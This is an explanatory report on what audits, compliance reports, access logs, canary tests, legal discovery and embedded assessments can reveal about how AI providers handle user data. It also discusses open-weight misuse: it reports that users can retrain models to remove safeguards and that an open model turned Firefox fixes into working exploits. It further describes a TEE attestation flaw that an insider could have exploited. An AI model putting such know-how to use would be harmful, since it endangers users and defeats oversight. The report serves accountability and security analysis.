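A downloaded model falls further behind the best hosted models as they improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind them when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If Moonshot never released another model, a user who kept this one would be about two years and three months behind by December 2028. The model also wouldn't know about laws or events after its training, although the user could supply documents about them. Users can switch to another developer's model, so they would be stuck with an old one only if all developers stopped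 releasing weights. They can also decide for each task whether using a better hosted model is worth the loss of privacy.

### Open weights and misuse

Running a model locally also prevents the provider from monitoring it for misuse. The provider cannot connect questions that a thief asks on different days, suspend the thief's account or warn the victim. People who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

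In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks covered six releases, needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each.

Defenders of open weights can reply that hosted models reach the same abilities first. Barry measured how far open models lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The lag gives software companies time to find and repair flaws with hosted models. But this helps only if the repairs are installed in time, and in the Firefox case the model used the repairs to find where to attack.

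Developers can also make a model less dangerous before they release it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. This should make attacks harder for people with little expertise. A skilled group could still try to train the missing abilities back in, and other developers don't have to take the same precaution.

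The misuse objection is a strong argument against publishing the weights of very capable models, but it gives people little reason to avoid using weights that are already public. Attackers would still have their copies of GLM 5.3 if the lawyer went back to a hosted service. The objection could still affect the lawyer later, because a developer or government that accepts it may stop the release of stronger models.

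## What audits can and cannot establish

Someone who runs a model on their own laptop can check whether it sends out any data. People who use a hosted model cannot see what happens inside the provider, so they depend on outsiders who can, or on traces of the provider's conduct.

Users mostly want to know whether the provider has kept, read or trained on their prompts. The audits that AI companies advertise usually check something narrower, such as whether staff followed an approval procedure last year.

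### Compliance reports

A business that asks an AI company how it protects data will often get a SOC 2 report, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AI company describes its system and its controls, such as requiring a manager to approve each employee's access to customer data, and hires an accounting firm to examine them. In a Type I report, the firm gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a set period, usually three months to a year. Control Institute's *Auditor's Opinion* notes that neither type certifies that the company had no breaches.

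The AI company pays for the report and chooses the auditor, the products and the period. The report must cover security, but the company can leave out availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the company's Type II report covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT in every category except processing integrity. The page does not list the consumer version of ChatGPT, so someone on the Free plan should not treat the report as evidence about their own chats.

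ISO certificates cover a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk. OpenAI's information security and privacy certificates cover its API and its Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI and Anthropic follow ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, and OpenAI applies it to consumer products too. OpenAI also says the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has evaluated its business products, but a badge on the same page labels this a self-assessment.

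Suppose a company's staff opened customer data 3,000 times last year, including 30 times without approval. A SOC 2 auditor who checks a random sample of 25 has only a 22 per cent chance of finding any of the 30. The auditor would also have no objection if a manager had approved an engineer's request to copy customers' chats into a research project, because the control requires only that access be approved.

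These reports do help expose careless companies, because a company that never recorded its approvals will have nothing to show the auditor. The rules may also improve. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on new criteria until 15 January 2027. In November, the AICPA also proposed changes to how companies write their system descriptions (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Customers rely on these descriptions to learn what the auditor examined.

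### When the auditor depends on the client

An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to look too closely. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports, of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who simply approved them (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group found that 493 of the 494 reports it examined were nearly identical.

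According to Inc., Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain the repeated wording but not invented evidence. Several of Delve's clients, including the dictation app Wispr Flow, have announced that they are moving to its rivals. The allegations matter to AI users because many use a model through a smaller company's product, and that company may also handle their prompts.

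KPMG warns that business ties between auditors and the makers of SOC 2 software can threaten an auditor's independence through undue influence and self-interest. This conflict of interest is real, although KPMG also sells audits and gains if customers distrust cheaper competitors.

### Paid reviews of confidential services

Companies that run confidential services also hire security firms to examine the technology. These reviewers read source code and try to break the system, so they can find flaws that an accountant would miss.

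Meta hired two firms to review Private Processing, which provides AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits found 28 problems (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*), and NCC Group found 21 (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*). NCC Group also reviewed Google's Private AI Compute (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*).

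| Review | Effort | Findings | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues, for Meta | 12 engineer-weeks | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed | Physical attacks; software from other companies |
| Bakos Lang and colleagues, for Meta | 115 person-days | 21 in all | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks | Other companies' services; outside code the system uses |
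| Anderson and colleagues, for Google | 100 person-days, 15 of them on the public report | Most notable ones rated low | Google was working on fixes | The platform based on AMD chips; phone apps |

One flaw in Meta's system could have let an insider read messages without failing attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the protected virtual machine loaded a settings file after the hardware had measured its software. A malicious employee could have added a line to that file that made the machine load an extra program. The measurement would still have matched the approved version while the extra program copied every message. Meta now restricts what the file can contain and rejects dangerous settings.

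The attestation reports also lacked a fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one protected machine could have reused its report and keys on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a particular connection.

In its full report, Trail of Bits lists two of the eight high-severity problems it found as only partly resolved. Its statement that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model is therefore slightly too generous. Meta chose not to fix eight less serious problems and gave its reasons for each.

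There is a good case for this kind of audit. The auditors had the source code and access to working machines, and they found serious flaws before WhatsApp's users depended on the system. Volunteers with only the published binaries would probably have taken much longer to find them. Trail of Bits argues that the flaws came from how Meta built the service, not from the idea of a trusted execution environment (TEE), and that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes.

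NCC Group also published an awkward conclusion about Google despite accepting payment. Anderson and colleagues found that Google had robustly limited the risk to user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose it. They explained that Google's central authorisation system could approve a modified server that sends copies of users' data elsewhere. They considered some power of this kind unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the data.

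The reviewers also had to accept several of Google's claims without checking them independently. They lacked permission to inspect some systems directly, so Google demonstrated over a shared screen that crashing a program did not save its memory. Google said that only three programs handle raw user data, and the reviewers could not confirm that no others do. The review also left out phone apps, which contain the software that decides which servers to trust.

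Google says an external auditor "validated" its design against strict privacy and security guidelines. This fairly summarizes the design review, but it leaves out the exception for a decision by Google itself, which matters most to a user worried about new management.

### Logs of who opened the data

A log of staff access directly addresses one of the user's questions, whether anyone at the company has read their prompts. Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof log for retained data. This restrains its reviewers, who cannot alter the entries, more than the company itself, which runs both the log and the system that holds the data.

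Anthropic's description of the log does not mention anyone outside the company reading it. Anthropic offers access records to some organisations, but not to people on consumer plans.

A customer that receives these records can test them by asking Anthropic in writing to look at a particular conversation. If no entry appears, something is wrong. If an entry appears, the customer knows that Anthropic logs access through its normal review tool, but not whether someone could read a backup copy without using that tool.

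A company could make its log harder to rewrite by publishing a hash of it every day. The hash would not reveal whether the company had left out an entry, but an outside auditor could look for missing entries by comparing the log with the storage system's own records of who opened which files.

### Planting a string to detect training

Customers don't need the provider's records to test whether a model was trained on their prompts. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues inserted random strings, which they called canaries, into training data and measured how much more likely the trained model was to produce them than similar strings.

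Suppose a hospital invents 1,000 sentences that say "The Larkspur ward code is" followed by nine random digits. It picks one at random, includes it in its prompts and keeps the other 999 secret. When the provider releases a new model, the hospital ranks all 1,000 sentences by the probability the model assigns to each.

If the model has never trained on the planted sentence, nothing distinguishes it from the others, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. Carlini and colleagues express the result as a number of bits:

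exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

First place out of 1,000 gives about 10 bits, while 500th place gives 1. A hospital that ran the same test on 20 models would have about a 2 per cent chance of seeing at least one first place by luck, so it should decide beforehand which models to test and what result would count.

A first place is convincing because the sentence was chosen at random. Jie Zhang and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that most tests using ordinary text have no reliable false-alarm rate. To calculate one, the tester would need similar text that the model was certainly not trained on, which is very hard to find. The hospital's 999 unused sentences provide such text.

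Membership tests, which check whether a model was trained on a given text, perform poorly on large models. Researchers often score them by how frequently they rank a text from the training data above one from outside it, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

- Michael Duan and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing.
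- Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a stronger and much more expensive method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). On models with up to a billion parameters, it still scored below 70 per cent under practical conditions.
- Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted sequences in books for *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. They reached 75 per cent with sequences of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times each. They could not detect medium-length sequences repeated 100 times.

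A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that the provider did not train on the hospital's prompts. Suppose a test scores 70 per cent, the scores follow a bell curve, and the hospital treats a place in the top 50 of 1,000 as suspicious. A planted sentence that the model trained on would reach the top 50 only about 18 per cent of the time, and one it did not train on would get there 5 per cent of the time by luck. If the hospital had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the provider had trained on its prompts, a negative result should lower that only to about 9 per cent.

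The provider may also have removed random-looking or repeated text before training while keeping the rest of the hospital's prompts. Many hosted services do not reveal the probabilities needed to compute the ranking. The test works better if the customer can plant many strings, each with its own set of unused alternatives, because several fairly high ranks together can be strong evidence.

Only training changes the model's weights. If an employee reads a prompt, an advertising system analyses it or a research team borrows an idea from it, the model stays the same, so the planted sentence ranks no higher. In disputes such as Buckmaster's with OpenAI or the Copenhagen team's with Anthropic, a test like this could not settle whether staff had read the researchers' work.

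### Inspection with legal force

Regulators and courts can demand records that a company would not show to an auditor it had hired. Under the GDPR, European data-protection authorities can enter a company's premises and access its equipment and the personal data it holds. In the United States, the FTC often settles a case with a consent order, in which a company accepts binding conditions. Many of these orders require an independent assessor to examine the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

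A legal order does not guarantee a thorough audit. Under a 2012 consent order, Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. PwC concluded that the controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. But in December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order and imposed a stricter one. The FTC can now approve or remove the assessor, who has to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. These conditions would also improve an ordinary audit of an AI provider, but a provider has little reason to accept them voluntarily.

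In a lawsuit, each side has a right to inspect relevant evidence held by the other, a process called discovery. In the New York Times case, OpenAI set up machines on which the publishers' experts could search its training data. The publishers told the court in November 2024 that the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the experts' work. OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had requested and said it had no reason to think any files were lost.

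Legal discovery can reach the original training data, which SOC 2 auditors don't normally examine. But in the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI, experts searched that data for newspaper articles. A customer who wanted it searched for their prompts would need their own lawsuit. Discovery can also compromise users' privacy. In the same case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million user chats.

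### Outsiders working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four organisations would begin "embedded assessments", in which outside researchers use some of the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine how OpenAI's models behave, how well its safeguards work and whether its monitoring would catch a model that misbehaves. The assessments do not cover what OpenAI does with customers' data.

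Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows what an audit inside an AI company might look like. It describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce, which should make it easier for Transluce to criticise the company. However, OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

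Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a larger team of six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

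These terms are better in some ways than those of an earlier evaluation. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Critics say the programme falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time.

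Access to messages and staff would be even more important in an audit of data use. Two managers might discuss a decision to give a research team some customers' prompts long before anyone formally records it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering assessors source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. An assessor with that access, if assigned to audit data use instead, could trace where a training set came from and check whether it included prompts that OpenAI had promised to leave out.

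An audit of how a provider handles users' chats would give more people access to those chats, so it should begin with access logs, deletion records and lists of data sources. Assessors would need to open the chats only if those records were inconsistent.

### When the provider changes after the audit

Suppose a SOC 2 report covers all of 2026 and reaches customers in February 2027. In March, new owners take over the company and give its researchers access to stored prompts. The next annual report will not arrive until February 2028, so for eleven months customers' latest report will describe the old owners' controls. Companies often cover such gaps with a letter in which they, not the auditor, state that nothing important has changed.

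The new owners could also narrow the next audit by leaving out the privacy category or moving the researchers' copy of the prompts to a system the audit does not cover. The company could still truthfully advertise a SOC 2 Type II report. Customers would notice only if they compared the two reports' scopes, which a two-person law firm is unlikely to do.

Technical reviews also go out of date quickly. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that the code they reviewed might differ from the code Meta launched. In August 2025, they judged hardware attacks on Meta's system infeasible as long as the public log identified approved machines. Two months later, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine. A list of approved machines also doesn't protect users from Meta, because Meta owns those machines.

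Repeated reviews reduce this problem. Trail of Bits lists a further review of Google's Private AI Compute under September 2026, which fits Google's promise of continued outside audits. But the provider still decides when to commission the next review, and new owners could stop commissioning them.

A provider will find it harder to withdraw a check unnoticed if outsiders can run it at any time. Meta's *WhatsApp Private Processing* says that researchers can query its servers to verify which software they are running. Transparency logs can reveal a new software version soon after it appears. Customers can repeat a planted-string test whenever the provider releases a model, without asking permission.

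Someone has to keep looking inside the company to detect conduct that leaves no public trace. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments of AI companies' internal risks, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The proposal concerns model safety, but if assessors also examined data use on that schedule, customers could learn by summer of the new owners' March decision.
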